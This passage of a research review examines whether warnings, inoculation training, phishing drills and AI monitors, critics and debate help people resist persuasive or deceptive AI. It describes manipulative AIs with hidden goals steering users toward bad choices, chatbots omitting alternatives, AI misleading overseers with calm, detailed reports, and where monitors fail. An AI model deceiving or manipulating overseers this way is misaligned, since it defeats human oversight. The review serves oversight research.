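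Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimated that warnings cut the change in opinion by 48% (95% CI 37% to 60%). They also report the reduction as 2.06 points, but that is only 24% of the 8.42 points that participants without a warning moved on average.

The two figures differ because Orchinik and Rand averaged 32 percentages, one for each combination of topic and type of warning, with facts and emotional appeals counted separately in the housing experiment. Suppose a warning reduces movement by 3 points on each of two topics, and unwarned people move 4 points on one topic and 16 on the other. The reductions are 75% and 19%, which average 47%, but 3 points is only 30% of the average unwarned movement of 10 points. Orchinik and Rand also gave more weight to the more precise estimates, and an estimate that is precise in points may be imprecise as a percentage.

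Orchinik and Rand prefer percentages because the amount of movement varied so much between topics. That choice is right if a warning removes a similar share of the movement however persuasive the AI is. If a warning instead removes a similar number of points, it would do little against a very persuasive system. They found no significant variation in the percentage across topics, but the second experiment had only about 27 people for each combination of topic and warning condition, too few to reveal much.

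The 8.42 points may also overstate how much the AI persuaded people. Lin and colleagues, like Hackenburg and colleagues, could compare groups that heard different things. In this study, every participant talked with an AI about the topic, and it argued against their starting opinion unless that opinion was near the middle. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one when asked again, even without any persuasion, and this design can't separate that drift from the AI's effect. If this happened, the AI moved people by less than 8.42 points, and the warning removed a larger share of the real effect than the percentages indicate.

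The comparison between warned and unwarned people doesn't have this problem, because the warning was randomly assigned. But warned participants may be embarrassed to admit that the AI changed their minds, and so under-report how much their views moved. The donation partly protects against this, because real money depended on the answer, but it was only one of the five answers in the first experiment, and the second experiment had no equivalent.

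*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a larger effect from a test of two disclosure cards for a chatbot promoting a policy on behalf of a campaign. Opinions moved by about 13 points both among people who saw no card and among people whose card left out the chatbot's purpose. When the card also disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade and its practices, opinions moved by 6.3 points. People who saw this fuller card argued against the chatbot more in their own minds, as Petty and Cacioppo's account would predict. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative and the chatbot as about five points colder. Their resistance was not simply a result of leaving the conversation early.

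### Labels and warnings of intent

The two cards were otherwise identical, so the difference in their effects is good evidence that a label and a warning do different things. Readers learn from a label where a message came from, but they must work out for themselves whether that makes it less credible. A warning of intent gives them a direct reason to discount the message, because someone may have chosen its content to change their mind.

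Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested labels alone in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and some saw no label. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points compared with no label, and the 95% interval ruled out a reduction of more than about 2 points.

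About 95% of the participants told that an AI wrote the message believed it, so they had noticed the label but apparently didn't think it mattered. The label may even have reassured some of them, because it described the model as an expert. Its effect did not detectably vary with how much participants already knew about the policy. An overseer would gain even less from such a label, because they already know they are reading an AI's work.

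Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested a notice that falls between a label and a warning of intent. Microtargeting means choosing messages to suit what the sender knows about each person. The researchers selected people who scored very high or very low on openness to experience, a personality trait, and showed them real political advertisements from Facebook. Each person rated five advertisements that didn't match their personality and ten that did, five of which came with a popup. In the later two studies, the popup read that the advertisement appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and was probably the result of microtargeting.

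| Study | Participants | Not matched | Matched, with popup | Matched, no popup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

The figures are average ratings of persuasiveness out of 5. Matched advertisements kept most of their advantage when the popup appeared. The popup's effect was statistically significant only in Study 2b, and only narrowly.

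Carrella and colleagues go further and call the popup's effect practically equivalent to zero. Their test counted any effect smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, but matching itself added only 0.15 to 0.22 points. A popup could therefore have removed more than half of the advantage and still have counted as negligible. In Study 2b it removed roughly a third. The results show that the popup did not eliminate the advantage, but they don't rule out a modest benefit.

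The popup may also have told people little that they could use. People already know that a political advertisement is trying to persuade them, so the popup added only that this one suited their personality. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants took the match as a recommendation. Participants also knew that the personality data came from surveys they had chosen to answer, which may have made the targeting seem acceptable. By contrast, many people expect a chatbot to inform them, and learning that it has instructions to persuade changes how they understand the whole conversation.

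This may explain much of the difference between the results, but Carrella and colleagues asked people how persuasive the advertisements were and did not measure whether opinions changed. The two measures can differ. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), participants talked with a chatbot that adapted its replies to their bodily responses, and learned about this halfway through the session. Afterwards they rated the chatbot as much less persuasive, with no matching change in how far their attitudes moved. Since everyone learned about it at the same point, tiredness or practice could also explain the lower ratings.

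Knowing the intent doesn't always protect people either. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that transparency did not neutralise the influence of shopping chatbots instructed to promote sponsored products. The chatbots succeeded more by making the alternatives look worse, for example by describing them only briefly, than by praising the sponsored products. A shopper who knows about the sponsorship can discount the praise, but can't easily tell what the chatbot left out about the alternatives. An AI system could do something similar in a research report by describing its preferred explanation in detail and giving the others a sentence each. An overseer would have to know the alternatives already, or look for them, to notice.

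### Better judgment or less agreement?

None of these experiments can show whether warnings improve discernment. To measure it, researchers need questions with right and wrong answers, and an AI that argues for the right answer in some conversations and the wrong one in others. The political questions had no agreed answers, and as Orchinik and Rand point out, there are usually reasonable arguments on both sides. A person whose opinion changes less after a warning may have resisted manipulation or ignored a good argument, and would get the same score either way.

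Most of the few indirect clues suggest that warnings make people generally suspicious. If warnings helped people weigh arguments, warned people should reject weak arguments more than strong ones. Wood and Quinn found no sign that argument strength affected how much a warning helped, although few of their experiments were designed to test this. Orchinik and Rand found no sign that the warning's effect differed between factual and emotional appeals. If people resist mainly by thinking of reasons for what they already believe, a warning will protect their mistaken opinions as well as their correct ones.

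The warning reduced trust in generative AI by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which was not a statistically significant drop. Orchinik and Rand find this hopeful because they take it to mean that the warning acted at least partly on political persuasion specifically. But trust is a poor measure of discernment. Jones and colleagues' students rated a bad adviser as unreliable and followed it anyway. People could similarly keep their general trust in AI while rejecting more of its good arguments.

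If a warning only lowers agreement, it will help an overseer whose system is usually wrong and hurt one whose system is usually right. In the warning experiments, the AI always had instructions to persuade, so the warning was never a false alarm. An overseer's warning would cover every answer, and most of those answers might be honest. The experiments therefore measured the benefit of a warning but not its main harm, which is that a warned overseer rejects or delays good work.

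Researchers could measure both by adding a warning to an existing design. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, for example, all participants read the same mild caution, so the results cannot show what difference a warning makes. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half a stronger warning that the AI may be trying to mislead them, then check whether they reject more of its false answers than of its true ones. The participants should include specialists answering questions in their own field, because a warning can prompt people to look for an error, but they need to know the subject to recognise it.

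## Does training produce better judgment or only more suspicion?

Training can teach people to recognise particular tricks, and the largest analysis suggests it does so without making them distrust everything. However, people who can recognise a trick may still miss a falsehood, and much of the benefit can disappear within a month. In a large trial with hospital staff, who take a yearly course on such tricks, training made very little difference.

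Unlike a brief warning, training shows people how a persuader might try to influence them, usually with examples and sometimes with practice.

### Inoculation

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire studied beliefs that almost nobody disputes, such as the idea that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He suspected that people would give up such beliefs easily because they had never needed to defend them. He and Demetrios Papageorgis had some students read arguments for one of these truisms. Others read arguments against it, each followed by a refutation. Two days later the students read a strong attack on the truism.

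On a 15-point scale, agreement averaged about 12.6 among students who read no attack and 6.6 among those who read one unprepared. Reading supportive arguments beforehand raised the average after an attack only to 7.4, while reading refuted objections raised it to 10.3, preventing over half of the drop.

McGuire called this inoculation, because a weakened attack prepares people for a strong one, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. In his account, the weak attack shows people that their belief is vulnerable, which gives them a reason to prepare, and the refutation shows them how to answer. In another experiment, refuting some objections protected students against different objections almost as well as against the same ones.

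John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation in a 2010 meta-analysis. Inoculated people resisted later persuasion better than people with no preparation (d = 0.43) and better than people who had read only supportive arguments (d = 0.22).

These experiments measured whether people kept a belief, but keeping a belief is useful only if it is true. Another of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year to check for tuberculosis. Doctors no longer recommend this, so a student whom McGuire had successfully inoculated would have been defending bad advice.

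More recent training avoids this problem by teaching people about manipulation techniques that can appear in arguments on any subject. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* describes short videos about five of them, including false dilemmas, scapegoating and language meant to provoke outrage. Each video warns viewers that they may encounter misinformation, explains what is wrong with the technique and gives a harmless example, such as an incoherent argument from the cartoon *Family Guy*. In the online game Bad News, players use six techniques themselves to spread false stories on a simulated social network.

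### Spotting tricks and judging truth

Many inoculation studies cannot show whether training improves people's judgment or only makes them more suspicious. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combines 42 studies, of which 31 measured how credible people found misinformation but only 12 reported how well people told it apart from real information.

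Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* says critics raised this objection in 2023, when they reanalysed earlier experiments using signal detection theory. The method grew out of work with radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every blip as an aircraft will never miss one but will raise many false alarms. The method therefore uses both misses and false alarms to estimate separately how well someone tells aircraft from noise and how readily they say "aircraft". According to the reanalysis, people who had played Bad News or a similar game called more news false, whether or not it was true, and were no better at telling the difference.

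The researchers behind much of the inoculation work replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori et al., 2025), which applied the same method to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos made people better at separating reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious or more trusting overall.

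Stafford finds this impressive but not decisive, because all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false stories that are unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more experiments like them doesn't remove it. He gives some weight to an independent study by Hoes and colleagues (2024), which found a rise in general scepticism. But that study tested fact-checks and media literacy tips rather than inoculation games, so it is weaker evidence against inoculation than it may seem.

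Earlier experiments had mostly asked people to identify manipulation techniques, often in invented posts that made no claim that could be true or false. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) instead used headlines based on real true and false stories, both with and without emotional manipulation, in five studies with 7,286 participants. A video about emotional manipulation helped people notice it but did not make them better at judging which headlines were true.

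The measured benefit of training can depend heavily on the mix of test examples. Suppose a reader has learned to reject emotional headlines and accept all others, and then judges 50 true and 50 false headlines. If 10 of the true headlines and 40 of the false ones are emotional, the reader accepts 40 true and 10 false headlines and looks very discerning. If 25 of each are emotional, the reader accepts 25 of each and shows no discernment. The reader applies the same rule in both cases, but the rule helps only when emotional language is more common in false headlines than in true ones.

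The two papers can therefore both be right, and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky is an author of both. Simchon and colleagues measured how well people separate reliable from unreliable news, where the techniques may be a good clue. Pennycook and colleagues measured how well people judge truth when one of those techniques is no longer a useful clue. An overseer's task is closer to the second test, because a false research report can be written in calm language.

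Pennycook and colleagues did improve discernment when they combined the video with a prompt to think about accuracy. Discernment rose because people believed more of the true headlines, whereas general suspicion would have led them to believe fewer.

Other experiments suggest that people use their training less, or on fewer kinds of falsehood, outside the setting where they learned it. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* reports studies with 3,881 participants, some of whom scrolled through an imitation social media feed. Inoculation against emotional language did not reduce their engagement with real emotional tweets. Nothing directed their attention to individual posts, as being asked to rate each one would. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, training on accuracy made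 people slightly better at judging false statements against climate action (by 0.11 standard deviations), but no better at judging true statements or false statements in favour of action.

### The illusion of invulnerability

People may also ignore good training because they think only others need it. Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues studied this in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002). They taught students to judge authority figures in advertisements by whether they were real experts speaking about their own field. A model dressed as a stockbroker would fail this test.

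The lesson made advertisements with fake authorities less persuasive and advertisements with real ones more persuasive, so it seems to have improved the students' judgment rather than just making them cynical. In a second experiment, the effect carried over to new advertisements and lasted beyond the training session.

The third experiment tested whether students needed to see that they could be fooled themselves. Researchers told some students that they were vulnerable too, which did little. Other students first rated how convincing they found an advertisement with a fake expert. The researchers then had them look back at their rating and explained that if they had found the advertisement even somewhat convincing, they had been fooled. These students resisted fake authorities the most.

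Experts may need such a demonstration more than students do, because they have better reasons to think themselves immune. For example, the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study knew about framing effects but were still influenced by them.

Employees similarly misjudge what influences them. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2018 study by Williams, Hinds and Joinson of fake phishing emails that an employer had sent to about 62,000 staff. Appeals to authority and urgency made people more likely to click, and authority had the stronger effect. In focus groups at another company, however, employees said they relied on cues such as whether the sender was genuine. People who believe they check the sender have little reason to practise resisting authority.

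Training can add to this overconfidence. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of phishing training at a company, identified the training as a possible source of misunderstandings and overconfidence among employees. An overseer who has passed a course on AI deception might likewise take passing as proof that they are protected, and check less.

A demonstration would probably have to use mistakes in the expert's own field, since a cryptographer fooled by a fake stockbroker can reasonably say that finance isn't their subject. It also needs a question with a clear right answer. Researchers could show a radiologist a missed tumour, or a programmer a defect in code they had approved, but they could not show a philosopher that a verdict on the trolley problem was wrong. Training would therefore be hardest on the borderline judgments where overseers may be most open to influence.

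In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) applies the same idea to AI. Learners in his courses start with tasks where mistakes matter little, such as creative work, and move on to ones where they matter more. Along the way, they let AI systems mislead them, for example with invented citations, and practise deciding whether to accept an answer, check it or pass it to a human expert. He expects them to move from enthusiasm through disappointment to a more selective trust. His evidence so far is informal observation of his own students, and he describes the application to AI as untested.

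### Forgetting and boosters

An overseer might take a course once and then review an AI system's work for years. Most inoculation experiments cannot show whether the training would still help years later, because researchers usually measure its effect straight away. They did so in 35 of the 42 studies in the meta-analysis mentioned earlier.

In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 11,759 people and followed participants for about a month. One experiment used a written message about a petition that misleadingly suggested scientists disagree about human-caused climate change. Others used Bad News or a video about emotional language. Some participants also received a booster after eight or nine days. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, compared with people who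 had no training.

| Training | Straight after | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written message | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not detected | Not detected |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The written message lost about half its effect in the first eight days and much less over the following three weeks. This resembles an ordinary forgetting curve, which is steepest at the start. The rows are not directly comparable, because the experiments measured different things. For the written message, they measured how many scientists people thought agreed about climate change. For the game, they measured how reliable people found misleading posts, a rating that would also fall if people had become more suspicious of everything. Only the video experiments measured how well people separated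 manipulative posts from neutral ones.

The video results are also less consistent than they appear in the table, since Maertens and colleagues report elsewhere that the effect lost statistical significance within two weeks. They also found signs that quizzing people about the material helped preserve the effect, which may explain some of the difference.

The main video experiment compared three boosters. A video that repeated how to spot manipulative language, without warning of the danger, had the largest effect after a month (0.44). Showing the original video again gave 0.25. A reminder of the danger without the lesson gave 0.26, hardly more than the 0.23 among people who received no booster. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the ranking isn't certain. Across the experiments, however, people's memory of the training predicted their resistance better than their motivation did.

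If overseers forget in the same way, regular reminders that the system might deceive them would do little. A short refresher on how the system's misleading reports work would probably be more useful. But refreshers may not help every kind of training, since a booster had no detectable effect for Bad News, and the improvement from repeating the written message could be due to chance.

### People who know that they are targets

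Unlike the participants in these experiments, hospital employees have good reason to expect deception in their daily lives, because criminals regularly send them phishing emails. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an eight-month trial in 2023 with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health.

The employer sent everyone a fake phishing email about once a month, using ten different messages over the trial. Employees who clicked the link usually saw a notice of their mistake and some advice. The employer randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of this training or to a control group, which saw only an error page.

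Training lowered the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1–2% of recipients clicked on the link in some messages, compared with about 30% in others. More than half of the employees clicked on at least one link during the trial, including hundreds who first clicked on the eighth email.

The 1.7-point difference may understate how much the lesson helped those who saw it, because only people who clicked received it, and the comparison includes many people in the training groups who never clicked. However, every employee also had to take a general security course each year, and those who had just finished it did no better than those who had taken it many months earlier.

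Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees were no less likely to finish a repeat session than their first one, so boredom with the training is probably not the main reason they stopped early. Ho and colleagues think employees regard security as secondary to the task in front of them. This is some reason to expect training to work better on overseers, whose main task is to look for problems.

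Other controlled trials are little more encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues followed about 14,000 employees for 15 months, and those who received training after clicking later did worse than those who did not. The later trial that raised the concern about overconfidence found small improvements. But an email warning of consequences for failing future tests worked just as well, so most of the benefit may have come from the reminder.

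*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a more favourable result, a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months of fake emails followed by immediate feedback. However, a fall over time is hard to interpret, because changes in the difficulty of the emails can affect susceptibility more than training plausibly could. Staffing also affects the susceptibility rate. In the same organisation, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of the people caught, and the rate dropped in summer, when many people were on holiday.

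None of these trials measured discernment, because they counted only clicks on fake emails. Even the 1.7-point improvement could come from people ignoring more emails, including genuine ones. An employer could measure discernment by also recording how often employees ignore or report genuine requests.

AI systems can now write phishing emails tailored to each recipient. In a 2024 experiment with 101 participants, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that 54% clicked on a link in emails that an AI had researched and written, the same share as for emails by human experts. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) reports that people found more personalised emails more convincing and were more likely to say they would click. Those who would not click were less willing to report an email the more personalised it was, but the decline in their willingness to investigate it was less clear.

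Training people to look for generic or clumsy messages may therefore become less useful. However, the AI could not always identify which channel or form of request was normal in a workplace. An employee who knows how colleagues usually ask for things has a clue that doesn't depend on the quality of the writing. An overseer who asks for the raw data behind a result would also be using a check that doesn't depend on the writing. *Engineered Persuasion* recommends training people in verification and reporting, and comparing role-specific lessons with general ones, but it did not test any training.

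### Learning to spot lies

Lie-detection research tests judgment more directly, because participants see both lies and true statements. In a 2006 review, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people without training averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (2016), by Valerie Hauch, Siegfried Sporer and colleagues, combines 30 studies of training. Training raised overall accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation. In the 11 studies that reported lies and true statements separately, training improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and hardly changed accuracy on true statements (0.06).

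This looks like a modest gain in discernment, since suspicion alone would also have lowered trainees' accuracy on true statements. But what they learned depended heavily on which signs the training covered. When it covered signs of truthfulness instead of signs of lying, only their accuracy on true statements improved.

Training also worked better when it concentrated on the content of a statement, such as how much detail it contained, than on gestures or tone of voice. Content-based training would suit an overseer who reads text. But detail is a useful clue with human liars partly because inventing it takes effort, and a language model can produce it easily, as the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did. Overseers might therefore need to learn new clues from examples of AI deception, and those clues could stop working when the AI system changes.

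### What made training work?

Practice seems to help more than reading advice. In the hospital trial, some employees were given questions about an example email, while others were given a page of tips. Those who finished the questions were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who were given them but didn't finish. Finishing the page of tips brought no such benefit.

Ho and colleagues think that the interactive version taught something. People who choose to finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with, which could account for the 19%, but if that were the whole explanation, people who finished the page of tips should have done better too. Few people benefited, because employees completed at most about a quarter of these sessions. Practice also doesn't guarantee a lasting effect, as the players of Bad News showed.

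Sagarin and colleagues found that their lesson worked much better when students were shown that they had been fooled themselves. Phishing training always starts with people being fooled, yet it achieves very little. The difference is probably due to attention, since the students had to look at their own answer and learn exactly why it was wrong, while most employees closed the training page almost at once. Being fooled may help only if people then work out how it happened.

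A similar distinction may apply to feedback, which is probably more useful when it lets people see how they could have known they were wrong than when it only tells them so. Jones and colleagues' students became warier but no more discerning when they learned only whether their answers were right. Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers, however, checked code better after seeing which of their programs had failed. Hauch and colleagues found only small effects from training based on feedback.

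Whether repeating training helps also depends on what people repeat. Maertens and colleagues got their best result with the video when they refreshed people's memory of how the technique works. In the hospital trial, each additional page of tips an employee completed was associated with about 18% higher odds of failing later. The pages may not have caused the failures, since only people who kept clicking could complete several. But Ho and colleagues did not see the same pattern with interactive lessons, and they doubt that simply forcing people to spend more time on training would help.

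For overseers, the practice material may matter as much as the teaching method. A course that contains only deceptive reports rewards people for rejecting everything, as phishing tests do. Sagarin and colleagues included genuine experts as well as fake ones, and their students came to trust the genuine ones more. A course for overseers could do the same by mixing sound research with flawed research written in the same style, and by counting a wrongly rejected report as a mistake.

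## Does an AI helper protect the overseer?

An AI helper can protect lay participants from manipulation. In one experiment, private warnings from a second model more than halved a manipulative AI's success. But helpers also turn people against good advice, and when most advice is honest, this harm can outweigh the protection. The closest test with professionals is a trial in which physicians reasoned better when they could see ratings of an AI's recommendations.

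An AI helper can act as a monitor, a critic or a debater. A monitor reads the conversation between a person and an AI system and alerts the person when it detects manipulation. A critic points out possible flaws in the system's answer for the person to check. In a debate, the method Irving and Askell examined, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Critics and debaters address whether the answer is right, but monitors look for signs of manipulation, so they might miss a false result in a calm, well-written report.

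### Alerts during a conversation

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, gave 120 Prolific participants four decisions to make while talking with an AI. The AI had a hidden goal in two of the conversations, chosen at random, and gave honest help in the other two. Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and could send them private advice after each of the AI's messages, but could not block or change what the AI wrote. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash with no special training, a weaker model than the Gemini 3 Flash that played the manipulator.

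| Decision | What the manipulative AI wanted | Fall in its success with a warden (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an investment fund | A worse fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 |
| Giving a coding assistant access to files | Access to the whole home directory | 39 |
| Choosing a plan to present to a board | The bolder plan, despite signs of a worse payoff | 38 |
| Hiring one of two candidates | The weaker candidate | 19 |

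Across the four decisions, the manipulative AI succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The result for hiring alone could be due to chance. Some participants would probably have made the bad choice without any manipulation, and no group decided without an AI, so the 65.4% overstates the AI's influence. The 35-point drop doesn't have this problem because it is the difference between people with and without a warden.

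The warden also made participants 8.6 points less likely to make the right decision when the AI was honest. They followed the AI's advice less often in both conditions, but the fall was about four times as large when the AI was manipulative. General suspicion would explain a fall in both conditions, but not this difference. The gap between how often participants followed good advice and how often they followed bad advice widened by about 26 points, which is a gain in discernment. The experiments on static warnings could not have shown such a gain.

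The 8.6 points are a rough estimate because there were only about 240 honest conversations, and the true effect could be anywhere from near zero to about twice as large. Some of the false alarms did little harm. When the warden objected to an honest request for a folder, participants usually offered to share particular files instead of refusing to help. But in the investment task, the warden treated honest talk of expected returns as possible manipulation, which reinforced some participants' existing worries about the worst case.

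Hiring is probably the closest of the four decisions to an overseer's work, because it requires weighing mixed evidence without a simple rule. The warden helped least with hiring, and too often misclassified ordinary discussion of candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering.

### When most advice is honest

Half of the conversations in this experiment were manipulative, but a system might mislead its overseer far less often. The table shows how a warden would change the outcomes of 1,000 decisions if its effects on each kind of advice stayed the same.

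| Decisions with manipulative advice | Bad decisions prevented | Good decisions lost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 175 | 43 |
| 200 | 70 | 69 |
| 100 | 35 | 77 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 85 |

If both errors are equally bad, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about 20% of the advice is manipulative. When 1% is manipulative, preventing a bad decision would have to be worth about 24 times as much as making a good one for the warden to help overall. That could easily be true for decisions about an AI research agent that might sabotage its work. For routine approvals with little at stake, the warden would do more harm than good.

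The warden's effects might change, though, because people may stop heeding alerts that are nearly always false. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) give some figures in *AI Watchdog* on how often such alerts are wrong. In their study, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies were supposed to contain manipulation, such as flattery, or a warm description of a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. A separate model checked each reply for manipulation. In two of the five groups, when this model flagged a reply, an animated dog barked and a message named the suspected type of manipulation and prompted the participant to reflect.

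| Help | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on manipulation beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Alert that participants could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible alert had a statistically significant effect. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw this alert. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the alert that required a written reply to help most, because it forced people to think. But each group had only 30 people, and the difference between the two alerts could be due to chance.

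Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted attempts. The dismissible alert changed people's decisions without making them noticeably more aware of manipulation. An employer who relied on overseers to report manipulation might therefore receive few reports, whether or not the alerts were working.

This experiment measured how often people followed manipulative suggestions but not how often they followed honest ones, so the alert may have made people more suspicious in general. For the average participant who could dismiss the alerts, the monitor detected about nine of the ten scripted attempts and raised about four alerts on the other 18 replies, so roughly a third of its alerts were false.

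If the same monitor checked 100 replies of which only one was manipulative, it would raise about 22 false alerts and at most one correct one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people get used to repeated warnings and start to ignore them. Participants in both experiments finished in a single session, so neither experiment could show whether months of false alarms would have this effect.

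### Physicians who saw a second opinion

Qazi and colleagues had earlier shown that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice lowered physicians' scores. They have since tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. The physicians had all trained in using large language models, and could consult the recommendations or ignore them.

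Physicians in the treatment group also saw a notice of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating of each recommendation with a coloured light. The rating was three models' average confidence in the recommendation. The trial's registration lists the models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange if it was in between.

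The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group, which saw only the recommendations (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). As in the earlier trial, the scores covered physicians' reasoning as well as their diagnoses. The interval is wide, so the benefit could be very small or substantial.

If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, it would be about 15 points on those cases. But green or orange lights may have contributed to the gain by encouraging physicians to accept good advice, and red lights on good advice could have lowered scores. The overall score combines these effects. It also combines the effects of the ratings and the accuracy notice, because the treatment group saw both.

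The planted errors probably made the raters' task easier. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, was apparently the same model as the adviser, since the recommendations were attributed to ChatGPT-5.1. If the adviser had made its own mistake, this rater might well have made the same one and expressed high confidence in it. But the researchers wrote these mistakes, so there was no particular reason for GPT-5.1 to make them too.

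Like most of the other medical studies, the trial doesn't test whether the help would still work against an AI that argued its case. But professionals may benefit more from a warning light than lay participants do, because they know enough to find the error.

### Critics

AI critics give the person something more specific to check. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) recounts that in 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues introduced CriticGPT, a model that looked for bugs in code. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A company could still use such a critic to find more bugs, but the human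 reviewer would not add much of a check on the critic.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a way to use human judgment to improve on an AI's accuracy. They asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate, and built an AI fact-checker that searched the web to do the same. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the workers. But on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Giving those sentences to the workers and the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

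The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. When workers saw the fact-checker's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only its search results and quotations from sources, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

This design would be attractive for overseers because the helper collects evidence and leaves the conclusion to the person. However, as the workers gained practice, evidence alone stopped helping them, and the versions with more guidance made them less accurate. Overseers would be practised from the start, so an employer would need to keep testing whether its helper was still useful.

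Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, got a less encouraging result with people who had much more time. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

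The freelancers with the list answered 73% of the questions correctly, and those without it answered 74%. Both groups would have done about as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers, 75% of which were correct. Both also became more confident in those answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Specialists had judged that when GPT-4 was wrong, at least one suggestion in the list was likely to lead a non-specialist towards the right answer. But often fewer than half of the six suggestions were that useful, and the freelancers had to work out which ones mattered. They also had to find the evidence themselves, whereas Jain and colleagues' assistant found it for its users. A specialist might have recognised the important suggestions straight away, in which case this kind of help would suit overseers better than it suited the freelancers.

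A person can also review a critique of an answer instead of the answer itself. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), an AI answered 46.1% of a set of mathematics exam questions correctly. People were 53.1% accurate when they criticised its answers and 56.3% accurate when they criticised critiques. The extra step seems to have helped a little, but people who are wrong more than 40% of the time would still be poor overseers.

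### Debate with human judges

A debate gives the judge a critic for each side. Early experiments had mixed results on whether this helps. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, short debates in 2022 did not make judges more accurate on hard reading questions. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

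Khan and colleagues also tested single advisers, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. As Recchia and colleagues point out, judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Greater persuasive ability therefore helped judges when an equally able opponent could reply, but harmed them without one. This is a strong argument for debate if overseers can't resist persuasion unaided.

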